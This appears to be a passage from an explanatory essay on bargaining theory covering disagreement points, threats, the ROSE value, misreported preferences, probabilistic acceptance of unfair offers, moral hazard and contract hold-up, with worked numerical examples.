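Under the equilibrium fallback, Ann doesn't gain from every exaggeration. As long as she claims less than 4 for noise, she still appears to prefer quiet and gets 4. If she claims just over 4, she gets about 7, so a small change in her taste can matter a great deal. Under the threat point, each extra point she claims for noise gains her half a point, up to a claim of 10.

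The reader's objection is correct about the incentive, but it is a weak argument for using threats. For claims from 4 to 10, Ann gets the same amount under both fallbacks. The threat point leaves her less to gain from changing her preferences only because it already gives her 2.5 points for a threat she wouldn't want to carry out. If she never changes her preferences, Ben is much better off under the equilibrium fallback. The reader also thought the objection was not very strong, since this kind of bargaining doesn't reward honesty anyway.

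The same reader made another argument for threats. If Ann can decide in advance how she will act in every situation, a plan to be noisy after a breakdown gives her 6.5 instead of 4, so an agent that chooses whole plans by their results may have good reason to adopt it. But the plan works only if Ben believes it and pays. If he refuses to pay for threats, the plan leaves her a point worse off.

Another problem is that a game can have several equilibria. Suppose Ann and Ben drive towards a narrow bridge from opposite sides. If both slow down, each gets 6. If only one slows down, that driver gets 2 and the other goes first and gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. The fallback could be either Ann or Ben going first, since in both cases neither driver would want to change their action alone. With side payments, Ann gets 8.5 if the fallback lets her go first and 3.5 if it lets Ben go first, so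 they would have to bargain over the fallback before bargaining over the deal.

Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can base their actions on a shared random signal. A coin toss could decide who goes first, and neither driver would gain by ignoring the result. Each would then have a fallback of 4.5 and get 6 from the deal. But the drivers could also use a biased coin, which would give them different fallbacks, and Diffractor leaves open how to choose among these.

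An equilibrium fallback can reward a party for giving up an option. If Ann removes her brakes, Ben's best response is to slow down, so she gets 7 instead of the 6 she got with the coin toss. Under the threat point, removing her brakes would lower her utility from 6 to 4.5, which fits Nash's axiom that losing options can't help a party. However, the threat point rewards Ann for acquiring weapons.

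A comment on the post suggests basing the disagreement point on what happens when bargaining fails. Nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoid, so the mediator would have to rely on a record of the talks that do break down. This record would make bluffing harder, but Ann could influence it by being noisy after a failed negotiation. She would lose 1 point that evening. If the mediator then treated noise as her usual response, she would gain 2.5 points in every later deal.

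### Fixed fallbacks

Suppose a rule outside the negotiation gives Ben a right to quiet. The fallback is then a quiet evening, worth 4 to Ann and 6 to Ben, and Ann's taste for noise no longer affects it. As the last row of the table shows, she gains nothing by claiming that noise is worth 5 to her. If she claims 12, a noisy evening appears to add 2 points to the total, and the bargaining rule gives each party half of this surplus. Ann then has to make noise and pay Ben 7 to accept it. Since noise is really worth only 3 to her, she ends up with −4.

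The fixed right works well here because Ann and Ben have nothing to bargain about. If noise really were worth 12 to Ann, honest reports would again lead to a noisy evening and a payment of 7 to Ben, leaving her with 5. She could do better by claiming that noise was worth only 10.1. The surplus would then appear to be 0.1, so she would pay Ben 6.05 and keep 5.95. Ben could instead claim that quiet was worth 7.9 to him and receive 7.95. If both lied, noise would appear to lower the total, and they would miss a deal worth 2 points.

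Armstrong makes this point about all fallbacks that don't depend on the parties' reports. His picture proof still applies when the fallback is fixed externally, because it compares utility functions without shifting or rescaling them in a way that would move the fallback.

A better fallback can still limit what the honest party loses. In the example with plans A, B and C, Ann could force plan A on Ben, which gave her 10 and him 2, because no deal was worth 0 to both. Suppose they could instead postpone the decision, which would be worth 5 to each. Ben would then reject plan A and anything else worth less than 5 to him, so Ann would have to settle for a lottery between A and B. If she claims that A is 62 points better than postponing, B 38 points worse and C far worse, she gets a 39% chance of A and a 61% chance of B. Her true utility rises from 7 to 8.17, a gain of 1.17 instead of 3, and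 Ben's falls from 7 to 5.05 instead of 2.

For goods that nobody owns yet, equal division is a natural fixed fallback. Neither party can change it by inventing an outside offer or becoming harder to please, and each is guaranteed a bundle at least as good as half of everything. But a party that starts with half of everything can still gain by hiding which good it prefers, as in the wine and oil example. It can also misstate what the equal division is worth to it, as Ben did in Aziz and Brown's example when he claimed to like the camera.

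### What each party would have had alone

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a general way to keep threats out of the fallback. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asks which principles rational people would agree on if they bargained from a starting point that excludes what they could take by force. The starting point has to satisfy a proviso, adapted from John Locke, that people must not gain by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction. People may make others worse off only when necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves.

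In the original noise example, the proviso gives the same answer as Ben's right to quiet. Without Ann, he would have had 6, and she doesn't need to make noise to keep what she would have had without him. So she can't ask for money to leave him in peace, or collect $500 by inventing a way to hurt him.

After Ann has acquired her taste for noise, the proviso gives no clear answer. Alone, Ann would make noise and have 5, and Ben would have quiet and 6. That adds up to 11, but no evening gives them more than 10 in total, so they can't both do as well as they would alone. Noise leaves Ben worse off, and quiet without payment leaves Ann worse off. Someone has to decide whose baseline comes first. If it is Ann's, her new taste again brings her up to 7.5.

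Treutlein remarks that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on the default. If Ann has a right to make noise, Ben's paying her to stop is fair trade, but if Ben has a right to quiet, it is extortion, because she is charging him for something he already had. The bargaining rule can't settle who has the right, because it takes the default as given.

The proviso also depends on facts that nobody can observe. Ann and Ben already live next to each other, so each could exaggerate how well they would have done alone. In a dispute between two companies, someone would have to estimate what each would have earned if the other had never existed.

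Finally, a party with a strong threat needs a reason to accept the proviso. Gauthier argues that people will cooperate only with those who accept it. This gives Ann an incentive to comply unless she is powerful enough to do without her neighbours' cooperation.

### Spending money on a better fallback

Countries arm and companies hire lawyers partly to improve what they would get without a settlement. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies how the bargaining rule affects such spending. In its model, two parties dispute a piece of land. Each divides its workforce between producing goods and making guns, which improve its chance of winning a fight. The parties don't fight, because both prefer to divide the land, but the rule that divides it takes into account how they would have fared in a fight.

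They compare three rules: the egalitarian rule, which they call split-the-surplus; the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule; and the equal sacrifice rule, under which both parties fall short by the same amount of the most they could each get from an acceptable deal. When the parties are equally strong, they arm most under the egalitarian rule, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Since each gets half the land in any case, arming gains neither any land, and both are better off under the rules that lead to less of it.

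A simpler example shows why the rules differ. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, each has a utility of 10√y for y dollars, and each would get $25 without a deal. Each gets $50 under every rule in the table. Then Ann raises her fallback to $36.

| Rule | Ann's new share | Gain from the better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | $57.05 | $7.05 |
| Nash | $55.78 | $5.78 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $55.74 | $5.74 |
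| Equal sacrifice | $54.66 | $4.66 |

The extra $11 raises Ann's fallback from 50 to 60 points, and the egalitarian rule counts all 10 in her favour. Under equal sacrifice, her fallback matters only because it limits what Ben could get. His maximum falls from $75 to $64, but he loses only 6.6 points because a dollar adds less utility to a large share than to a small one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses both the fallbacks and the maximums, so its result lies in between. Anbarci and colleagues examined the Nash rule only in simulations, where it behaved much like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

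Their ranking can fail when the parties are very unequal. The rule then affects both how much the parties arm and which of them gets more, so there may be no rule that both prefer. In the numerical examples, however, this happened only when the differences were large, and neither the egalitarian nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was ever best for both parties.

Under equal sacrifice, people can gain by misreporting their utilities if the mediator has to ask for them. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100 and have no fallbacks. Ann claims that a dollar is worth a points to her, and Ben claims b. If she gets x dollars, her sacrifice is a(100 − x) and Ben's is bx, so her share is 100a/(a + b). If Ben claims one point per dollar, Ann gets $50 by claiming one and $66.67 by claiming two. So although equal sacrifice discourages arming, it rewards people for exaggerating how much they value money, whereas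 the egalitarian rule rewards them for understating it.

Anbarci and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning may explain why diplomats condemn threats while their governments keep arming. If such statements help maintain a norm that threats should have little effect on a settlement, each side has less reason to spend money on threats.

### When nobody negotiates

Treutlein applies bargaining theory to agents who are in distant parts of a very large universe and can't communicate. If the agents reason alike, each agent's decision is evidence about what the others will decide, so they may all do better by following a compromise. But it is unclear what it would mean for bargaining to fail when the agents never negotiate.

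An obvious disagreement point is the outcome where each agent pursues only its own aims. Threats seem out of place because no agent can carry one out. Treutlein doesn't rule them out completely, because the agents don't really bargain in this setting either, yet bargaining theory might still help identify a compromise they would all expect.

With three or more parties, the obvious disagreement point, where everyone pursues only their own aims, can guarantee one party too much. In one of Treutlein's examples, with names added, it gives Ann and Ben 5 each and Cora 15. But Ann and Ben can get 8 each by working on a goal they share, which leaves Cora with 5. No compromise can give Cora 15 and the other two 8 each, so Ann and Ben have no reason to join an agreement that guarantees Cora 15.

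Treutlein suggests a fallback that allows for this. Each party gets the best it could do if the others formed the groups that were worst for it, as long as every group chose a compromise that was Pareto optimal for its own members. The others may leave Cora out, but not hurt her just to weaken her position. Her fallback drops from 15 to 5, while Ann's and Ben's stay at 5. Nobody can change such a fallback with a false report, because nobody sends reports, but it still depends on what the parties want and what they can do.

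### Who can move each fallback

Every fallback leaves someone a way to influence it. Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value as another way to reduce the influence of threats. The table covers the fallbacks discussed so far.

| Fallback | Who can move it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Outside options, with the surplus split evenly | The party with the option | Invent or find a better offer, even one it would never take |
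| What the parties get during the talks, with outside options as a lower limit | Either party | Improve its income during the talks, or find an offer that beats the deal |
| Threat point | Either party | Find new ways to hurt the other side, or hide what hurts |
| Equilibrium | Either party | Acquire or claim a taste for the harmful action, give up an option, or press for a favourable equilibrium |
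| Record of past breakdowns | Parties whose talks have failed | Carry out threats after a breakdown |
| Fixed right or equal division | Whoever sets the rule | Choose a baseline that favours one side |
| What each would have had alone | Whoever judges the baseline, and parties who can mislead that judge | Overstate how well a party would have done alone |

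## Can a bargaining rule ignore threats altogether?

When the threat point is the fallback, Ann collects $500 for having an option that would cost Ben $1,000, even if she doesn't want to use it. In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, a rule that aims to make such options worthless. Suppose one party acquires a button that destroys some of another party's utility. Pressing it takes nothing away from the party who presses it, and it can be combined with any other action. Diffractor requires that adding the button leave everyone's payoff unchanged, however much utility it can destroy.

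The CoCo value fails this requirement. It is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of axioms, so any rule that meets the requirement must break at least one of them. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* gives up the axiom that having more actions available never hurts a player, and uses the game of Chicken to show why. A sensible opponent swerves if Ann's car has never had a steering wheel, but would ask her to swerve some of the time if she could steer, so the ability to steer hurts her.

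At the narrow bridge, Ann got 7 and Ben 2 when she had no brakes. If a rule gives this outcome and satisfies the axiom, Ann must get at least 7 when she has brakes, and by the same argument so must Ben. But their combined payoff can be at most 12, so no rule can do both. The CoCo value satisfies the axiom by giving the driver without brakes only 4.5 instead of 7.

### When only one party can act

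Suppose Ben chooses between plans A, B and C, and Ann can influence his choice only by paying him. The plans are again worth 10, 7 and 2 points to Ann and 2, 7 and 10 to Ben, and a unit of money is worth one point to each of them. Without a payment, Ben would choose C. Plan B has the highest total value, 14, so Ann offers him 3 units of money to choose it, plus a cent to give him a reason to accept. Ignoring the cent, Ben gets 10, the same as without the payment, and Ann gets 4 instead of 2.

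In such games, the ROSE value gives the party that acts the most it could have had without any payment, and gives the party that pays the rest of the highest possible total.

Ann and Ben could instead split the 2-point surplus evenly, but Diffractor also wants tiny changes in preferences to have only tiny effects. When the neighbours used an equilibrium fallback and split the surplus, Ann's payoff jumped from 4 to about 7 once she valued noise at slightly more than 4. Under the ROSE value, her payoff rises smoothly from 4.

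Diffractor proves that no other division meets five conditions when only one party can act:

- A button that destroys utility changes nothing.
- The parties reach the highest total.
- Nobody gets less than they could guarantee themselves.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing option changes nothing.
- More options never hurt the party that acts.

The last condition keeps the rejected axiom for the one case where Ann has no action she could adjust in response.

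The proof starts from a game in which plan C is replaced by a plan D, worth 4 to Ann and 10 to Ben. Ben can guarantee himself 10 by choosing D, and Ann can guarantee herself 4 by refusing to pay. The highest total is 14, so they must get exactly these amounts. Giving Ben a button that destroys up to 2 of Ann's points doesn't change the amounts. He can now produce the same result as plan C by choosing D and pressing the button, so adding C as a separate option doesn't change them either. Removing the button and plan D then gives the original game. Ben has lost options, so he can't get more than 10, but he can still guarantee himself 10 by choosing C. Ann gets the remaining 4.

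### When both parties can act

For two active parties, Diffractor averages the results of two imaginary "initiative games". In the first, Ann has the initiative and commits to an action, or to a probability for each action. Ben would respond with whatever suits him best, so Ann pays him just enough to choose the response that gives the highest combined payoff instead. She picks the commitment that leaves her the most after this payment. Ben then proposes moving to the outcome with the highest combined payoff in the whole game, guarantees Ann the amount she already secured, and keeps the rest. In the second game, they swap roles.

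For each action a that Ann could choose, let s(a) be the highest total payoff then possible minus the most Ben could then get for himself. The most Ann can extract, sA, is the largest value of s(a) across her actions, and sB is defined the same way for Ben. If M is the highest total payoff in the game, Ann gets (M + sA − sB)/2.

At the bridge, the drivers get 6 each if both slow down. If only one does, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If Ann doesn't slow down, the highest total is 9 and Ben can get 2, which leaves her 7. If she slows down, the highest total is 12 but Ben can get 7, which leaves her 5. She can therefore extract 7, and so can Ben, so each has a ROSE value of 6. If Ann has no brakes, she can still extract 7, but Ben can extract only 2 and the highest total is 9. Her value is then (9 + 7 − 2)/2 = 7.

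Suppose Ann has her brakes back and also has a button that destroys 5 of Ben's points. Pressing it lowers both the total and Ben's own best result by 5. The difference between those two numbers stays the same, so Ann still gets 6. The CoCo value would give her 8.5.

Diffractor is less sure of this extension than of the case with one active party, because the extension lacks an equally convincing proof that no other rule works.

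### Threats with conditions attached

The button hurts Ben equally whatever he does. Suppose Ben again chooses the plan, but Ann can set a trap that hurts him only if he chooses a plan other than A. The table compares this trap with an ordinary button. Ben gets 14 minus Ann's amount.

| What Ann can do besides paying | Ann's CoCo value | Ann's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 |
| Press a button that destroys 20 of Ben's points | 13 | 4 |
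| Set a trap that makes B and C worth 0 to Ben | 8 | 7 |
| Set a trap that makes B and C worth −20 to Ben | 11 | 7 |

When Ann has the initiative, she sets the trap and plan A becomes Ben's best choice, so she can claim 10. When Ben has the initiative, he claims 10. Each averages 7. A more harmful trap doesn't help Ann, because she never gets more than the highest utility she could have without being paid. Conditional threats therefore still help the threatener under the ROSE value, but the gain depends on what the threatener can get for itself, not on how much the threat would hurt the other player.

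One reader asked whether a rule should ignore all such threats. Someone who can defend their gold against a thief also makes one of the thief's options worse, and it seems reasonable that this should improve the owner's position. Diffractor later reported a different candidate that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

### The baker's loss

Another reader described a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Both options are worth nothing to him, so the ROSE value gives him one cent, even if the ingredients cost $1.

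The reader suggests that the baker phone the customer before he bakes. At that point he can still avoid the cost of baking, so she has to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she does. The baker now covers his costs but makes almost no profit.

The result changes if the baker can name a price and refuse to sell the loaf for less. If the loaf is worth $4 to the customer, the baker gets $4 when he has the initiative and nothing when she does, so he averages $2. His payoff therefore depends on whether the description of the game includes his power to hold out for a price. Like Ann's trap, that power takes effect only if the customer refuses.

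### Three or more parties

Diffractor first tried to extend the two-party rule by treating every pair of opposing coalitions as two large players. Each party would then get its Shapley value, its average contribution to a group as the parties join in random order.

Ignoring threats can leave a party with less than its maximin payoff, the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Diffractor's example is a house-share with a bomb that counts as one of the players. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Almost every coalition is 1 point worse off when the bomb joins, because the coalition's total then includes the bomb's −1 for not exploding. The bomb's Shapley value is therefore close to −1, which is less than the 0 it can guarantee itself by exploding.

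The final version puts the parties in a random order of initiative, and each extracts what it can from those who come later. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". Every party now gets at least its maximin payoff. Diffractor has not proved that a solution always exists for games without payments.

ProgramCrafter (2024), in *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, suggested two variants. One averages over sequences of decisions instead of over orderings of the parties, and the other assumes that part of every payment is lost. ProgramCrafter asked how to develop them and offered no results.

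### How little the disagreement point matters

When the parties can't pay each other, Diffractor converts their utilities into an imaginary currency. The exchange rate comes from the slope of the Pareto frontier, the line of Pareto optimal deals, at the deal under consideration. Each party's maximum is the best it could get from a deal that leaves the other party no worse off than having no deal. A deal is a ROSE point if both parties fall short of their maximums by the same amount in this currency.

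The Nash rule equalises the parties' gains over the disagreement point, measured in the same kind of unit. The ROSE rule instead measures how far each party falls short of its maximum, so the disagreement point matters only if it changes one of those maximums.

Suppose Ann and Ben can't pay each other and must agree on plan A, B or C, or each get 0. Both rules can choose plan B. If Ben would instead lose 100 points without a deal, the Nash rule switches to plan A, which gives him 2. Plan B remains a ROSE point because Ann's maximum is still the 10 she gets from plan A, which Ben already preferred to no deal.

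A bargainer can still gain by improving their fallback. When Ann and Ben divide $100, a $20 outside offer to Ann lowers the most Ben could get from $100 to $80, and Ann gets $60, as she would under the Nash rule. Inventing the offer therefore works as well as it does under the Nash rule.

A problem can have several ROSE points. In the example with three plans, a lottery with a 20% chance of plan A and an 80% chance of plan B is also a ROSE point. It gives Ann 7.6 and Ben 6, and a similar lottery between B and C gives Ann 6 and Ben 7.6. All three points are at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who chooses the plan, which gives each of them 6.

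Diffractor suggests that the parties bargain again over which ROSE point to use, with a new fallback that gives each party what it would get at its worst ROSE point. Here the fallback would be 6 each, and Ann's ROSE points would range from 6.8 to 7.12. After another round, they would range from 6.96 to 7.024. Diffractor expects the disputed amount to shrink quickly but has not proved that it always does. A commenter pointed out that a stubborn party could still threaten to wreck the deal over the last small amount.

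### Lies and changed tastes

A bargaining rule can ignore threats and still reward a party for lying about its preferences. None of Diffractor's theorems concerns false reports. One shows that small changes in the utility functions have limited effects on the payoffs, but a party can report a utility function that is very different from its real one.

The noisy neighbour example shows how much there is to gain. A quiet evening is again worth 4 to Ann and 6 to Ben. The table shows Ann's utility, measured by her original preferences, whether she changes her taste for noise or lies about it.

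| Rule | Noise worth 3 (true) | Noise worth 5 | Noise worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat point | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Equilibrium fallback | 4 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| ROSE value | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Ann gains less from a modest exaggeration under the ROSE value than under the equilibrium fallback. But once she claims that noise is worth more than 4 to her, she gains a full point for each extra point she claims, up to a claim of 10. That is twice as much as under the threat point, because Ben has to compensate her in full for what she appears to give up by being quiet.

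Ben has no reason to lie in this game. The price of a quiet evening depends only on Ann's report, so by reporting honestly he buys quiet exactly when it is worth that price to him. Subsidised trade made both parties honest in the same way. The ROSE value makes only the paying party honest. Because no outside money comes in, the party that acts is paid whatever it claims to lose.

Armstrong's lie also works when the parties can't pay each other. If Ann claims that plans B and C are each worth −30 to her, the only ROSE point is a lottery that picks A with 87.5% probability and C otherwise. Ann's true utility is then 9 and Ben's is 3. With a more extreme claim, she can bring the probability of A as close to 100% as she likes. Armstrong's general proof also applies, as long as the rule selects an equal ROSE point in symmetric problems. If Ann really comes to hate B and C, she gets the same deal,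 unless Ben can insist on bargaining by her original preferences.

### Accepting unfair offers only some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that a party offered a deal it considers unfair should accept only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the party considers fair. Two parties with different ideas of fairness can then still cooperate, and neither gains by exaggerating what it deserves. The policy doesn't include a way to determine which deal is fair.

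Armstrong suggested a variant in which each party gets the amount the other considers fair for it. If Ann thinks $50 each is fair and Ben thinks $60 for him and $40 for Ann is fair, Ann gets $40, Ben gets $50 and $10 is wasted. Commenters objected that each party then controls only the other's payoff, so it can punish or threaten the other without reducing its own.

In a later version, the responder accepts unfair offers only with some probability. *Ultimatum Game* describes this for an ultimatum game over $10, where both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose Ann is the proposer, and Ben considers $5 each to be fair. If she offers him $4, she would keep $6, so he accepts with a probability just below 5/6. At 83%, Ann averages $4.98, slightly less than the $5 she would get from a fair offer. Ben averages $3.32, whereas he would get nothing if he always refused such an offer.

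The same page lists how often people accepted such offers in one set of experiments. The table compares them with the policy.

| Offer | Policy accepts | Proposer's average | People accepted | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | 20% | $1.80 |

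People punish low offers much more than the policy requires. This may make sense if some responders accept low offers too readily. Suppose most people accept $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one in 14 accept it with 90% probability instead, offering $3 earns the proposer more than offering $5.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies the policy to Chicken. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if you swerve and −100 if you don't, compared with 2 from the fair outcome. If you swerve with 97% probability, that driver gets 1.85 on average, so committing leaves them worse off than the fair outcome would.

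Ann has to believe in Ben's policy before she makes her demand, as in the case where she rejected anything below $80. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer told an employer that the chance of staying in the job would be 90% after an average rating and lower after a worse one. The rating was average, and the writer rolled a die and stayed, but the employer never saw the roll. A commenter also objected that a proposer who has already committed to a low offer won't respond to the policy at all. Readers of Samin's post likewise pointed out that threateners have the same reason to commit themselves as their targets do.

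Repeated offers are also a problem. If Ann can try again after a refusal, she can demand $9, get it about half the time and otherwise settle for $5, for an average of about $7. Samin's solution is to refuse first offers from anyone who might improve them, and to randomise only whether to accept the final offer.

Programs that can read each other could check such policies in advance. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI systems that choose programs to bargain for them. One simple program demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. It couldn't prove that Ben would give in, because his policy accepts unfair demands only some of the time.

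Even if Ann believes Ben, he can set the right probability only if he knows her utility function. Suppose she is risk-neutral but has convinced him that her utility is the square root of her money. She demands $9. Under that function, $9 is worth 3 and the fair $5 is worth 2.24, so Ben thinks he can safely accept with 74% probability. Ann actually averages $6.66, and Ben averages 74 cents. If she had been honest, he would have accepted with 55% probability, and she would have averaged $4.95.

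Ann gains here by looking cautious, although under the Nash rule she would want to look bold. The more cautious she seems, the less risk of refusal it appears to take to offset the advantage to her of a larger share. She would gain even if Ben judged fairness by the Nash rule and so thought the cautious Ann deserved only $3.33. He would accept her demand about 60% of the time, giving her $5.40 on average.

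Yudkowsky offered his policy in reply to Armstrong's proof that Pareto optimal rules reward lying. Some deals fail under it, so it isn't Pareto optimal, but it removes the reward for lying about what is fair, though not for lying about one's utility function. Samin advises people who know nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in to a threat. If Ben followed this advice and rejected every offer below $5, Ann's lie would earn her nothing, but an honest proposer who thought $4.99 was fair would also get nothing.

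## How does the same incentive arise in contracts?

A contract sets terms before the parties know how things will turn out. If it compensates whoever ends up worse off, each party has a reason to look worse off, as under the egalitarian rule. A contract can make lying harder by requiring proof, such as a set of accounts, but a party can still make the bad outcome happen.

Suppose Ann and Ben run separate market stalls and agree that whoever earns more on a given day pays the other half the difference. A full day brings in $100 and a half day $60, and each would pay $30 to avoid the extra hours. Without the contract, both work full days, because the extra $40 is worth more to them than the free time. With the contract, if Ben works a full day and Ann a half day, he pays her $20 and she has $80. If she worked a full day too, she would earn $100, but the extra hours would reduce its value to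 her to $70. She also does better with a half day if Ben works one. Ben faces the same choice, so both work half days and end up with $60 each instead of the equivalent of $70.

Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to make less effort, or take less care, when somebody else bears part of the cost. Inspecting Ann's till wouldn't help Ben, because she really earned only $60. If she had worked a full day and hidden $40, he would have paid her the same $20, but the $40 would still have existed.

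### The Samaritan's dilemma

The same thing can happen without a contract if one party can't bring itself to withhold help. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in a 1975 essay. In the table, which uses illustrative numbers, Ben decides whether to help Ann, and Ann decides whether to work.

| | Ann works | Ann doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Ben helps | Ben 8, Ann 7 | Ben 5, Ann 9 |
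| Ben doesn't help | Ben 4, Ann 4 | Ben 1, Ann 1 |

Ben prefers to help Ann whether or not she works. Ann knows this, so she doesn't work, and Ben gets 5 points. He would get 8 if he could convince her that he would help only if she worked, since she would then get 7 for working and 1 for not working. But once she has stopped working, refusing to help would lower his payoff by 4 points. According to a ProMarket article, Buchanan was writing about the "strategic courage" that refusing takes, as well as the harm that help can do to its recipient.

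According to *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, the problem arises only if the helper is kind but also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing in return. That is why Ben's payoff in the table falls from 8 to 5 when Ann stops working. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* objects that there is no dilemma if the helper is altruistic enough, because the outcome is then Pareto optimal. The outcome in the table is also Pareto optimal, since every other outcome is worse for Ann, but Ben still gets 3 points less than he would if he could commit himself.

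### Does sharing more equally reduce effort?

Ray and Ueda (1996), in *Egalitarianism and Incentives*, use a model to examine the common assumption that the more equally a group shares what it produces, the less its members will work. Each member chooses how hard to work, and everyone can see the choice. The group then divides the output to maximise some measure of its members' welfare that takes into account the effort they have already made. Like Ben with his help, the group can't commit in advance to punishing people who do too little. Ray and Ueda compare the group to a central government that wants poorer states to develop but also wants to give them more money.

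They find that members work too little under most such measures, but the resulting loss of output disappears when the group cares only about its worst-off member. For groups of identical people, they prove that a more egalitarian measure never has to increase this loss.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben each have 12 hours a day and produce $10 worth of goods per hour worked. Each person's utility is the square root of the product of their income and their hours of free time. The disagreement point is that neither works, which gives both a utility of zero. They would do best to work six hours each.

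| Rule for dividing the output | Hours each works | Utility of each | What Ann loses if she alone works five hours instead of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3 | 16.4 | $0.77 |
| Nash | 4 | 17.9 | $5.00 |
| Egalitarian | 6 | 19.0 | $9.23 |

If Ann works an hour less, the two of them lose $10. Under the utilitarian rule, Ben bears almost all of this loss, because with these utilities money is worth more to a person with more free time. The egalitarian rule counts Ann's extra free hour as a benefit, so it gives her less money. Since this rule always gives both the same utility, Ann can't raise her own without raising Ben's. Six hours each already gives them the highest equal utility they can reach, so neither gains by working less.

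The same fix works for the market stalls. If Ann and Ben equalise their earnings minus the burden of work, Ben's full day counts as $70 and Ann's half day as $60. He then pays her $5 instead of $20, which leaves her with $65. She would have $70 if she worked the full day, so she does.

The common view that equal sharing discourages work is right about groups that ignore effort. If Ann and Ben split the money evenly however long each works, they work four hours each, while in a group of ten people like them, each would work only about 1.1 hours. Ray and Ueda say their results are no longer relevant if nobody can observe effort. Even when the results apply, the group may get stuck with nobody working if it can't produce anything without nearly everyone's effort. Ann may also exaggerate her dislike of work, which other people can't see as easily as her hours.

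### Renegotiation and hold-up

Parties often renegotiate a contract when circumstances change. The existing contract is then the disagreement point, because it stays in force if the talks fail. If there is no contract, or if either party can walk away from it, the disagreement point is set by the parties' outside options.

Suppose Ann and Ben can make a deal worth $100 and will split the surplus equally. Before they talk, Ann can spend $10 on finding another customer, which raises her outside option from $0 to $30. Her share of the deal then rises from $50 to $65, so she is $5 better off after paying the $10. Ben gets $35 instead of $50, and the $10 has produced nothing. If Ben does the same, each gets $50 from the deal, or $40 after the expense. Neither would want to save the $10 alone, because that would leave them with $35. Under the outside-option principle, Ann's $30 offer would gain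 her nothing.

The prospect of renegotiation also discourages useful spending, which is known as the hold-up problem. Suppose Ann could instead spend $30 to raise the value of the deal from $100 to $150. Once she has spent the money, Ben can insist on half of the extra $50. She would get back only $25, so she doesn't invest, and the two of them miss a net gain of $20.

### Designing the default terms

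A contract can reduce both kinds of waste by changing what happens if talks fail. If a court will make Ann supply Ben for $50, she has no reason to look for another customer, because she couldn't accept a new customer's offer. To encourage useful investment, the contract also has to name the right quantity. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) studies simple contracts that the parties sign before they invest and can renegotiate freely afterwards.

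Suppose Ann can spend $30 on a tool that saves her $10 on every unit she makes for Ben. The best quantity will be either two or six units, with equal probability. The tool therefore saves $40 on average and is worth buying.

| Quantity in the contract | What the tool brings Ann on average |
|---|---|
| No contract | $20 |
| Four units | $40 |
| Six units | $50 |

Without a contract, she has to share the whole saving with Ben. With one, half of her gain depends on the quantity in the contract, which determines what she would save if the talks failed, and the other half on the quantity they finally agree on. A contract for four units, the average of two and six, gives her the right incentive. With a contract for six, she would buy the tool even if it cost $45, which is more than it saves.

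This calculation assumes that courts order the parties to carry out the contract, a remedy called specific performance. Under this remedy, the contract for four units also gives Ben the right incentive to make an investment that adds a fixed amount to the value of each unit. Edlin and Reichelstein show that specific performance can lead both parties to invest efficiently if a separability condition holds. Roughly, the effect of an investment on each unit must not depend on how the uncertainty turns out.

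*Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) describes contracts that set default terms and also give one party all the bargaining power. If Ben has that power and the contract is for four units, Ann gets only what the contract guarantees her, including the $40 saving from her tool. Ben gets everything else, so he receives the full benefit of his own investments. According to Aghion and colleagues, a contract can shift bargaining power with penalties for delay or with a deposit that is refundable without interest. A party that has paid such a deposit forgoes interest for as long as the talks last, so it has more reason to settle quickly.

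A court can enforce specific performance without knowing what Ann invested or what the goods are worth to Ben, but it must know whether she delivered and, if she didn't, whether she refused to supply the goods or he refused to accept them. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) mostly considers cases where no outsider can tell who refused. A court can't punish a breach in such cases, so either party can refuse to trade and the hold-up problem returns.

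Courts often award expectation damages instead, where whoever breaks the contract pays the other party what that party would have gained from the deal. To calculate this amount, the court must estimate what the goods were worth. Edlin and Reichelstein find that this remedy can make one party invest efficiently but works poorly when both need to invest.

When only one party invests, *Cadillac Contracts and Up-Front Payments* (Edlin, 1996) proposes a contract for a very high quality or quantity, with payment in advance. Suppose Ben pays Ann in advance for six units. If only two turn out to be worth making, she delivers two and pays him what the other four would have been worth to him. She keeps the whole saving on every unit she makes, which again averages $40. Because Ben has already paid, he has little reason to break the contract.

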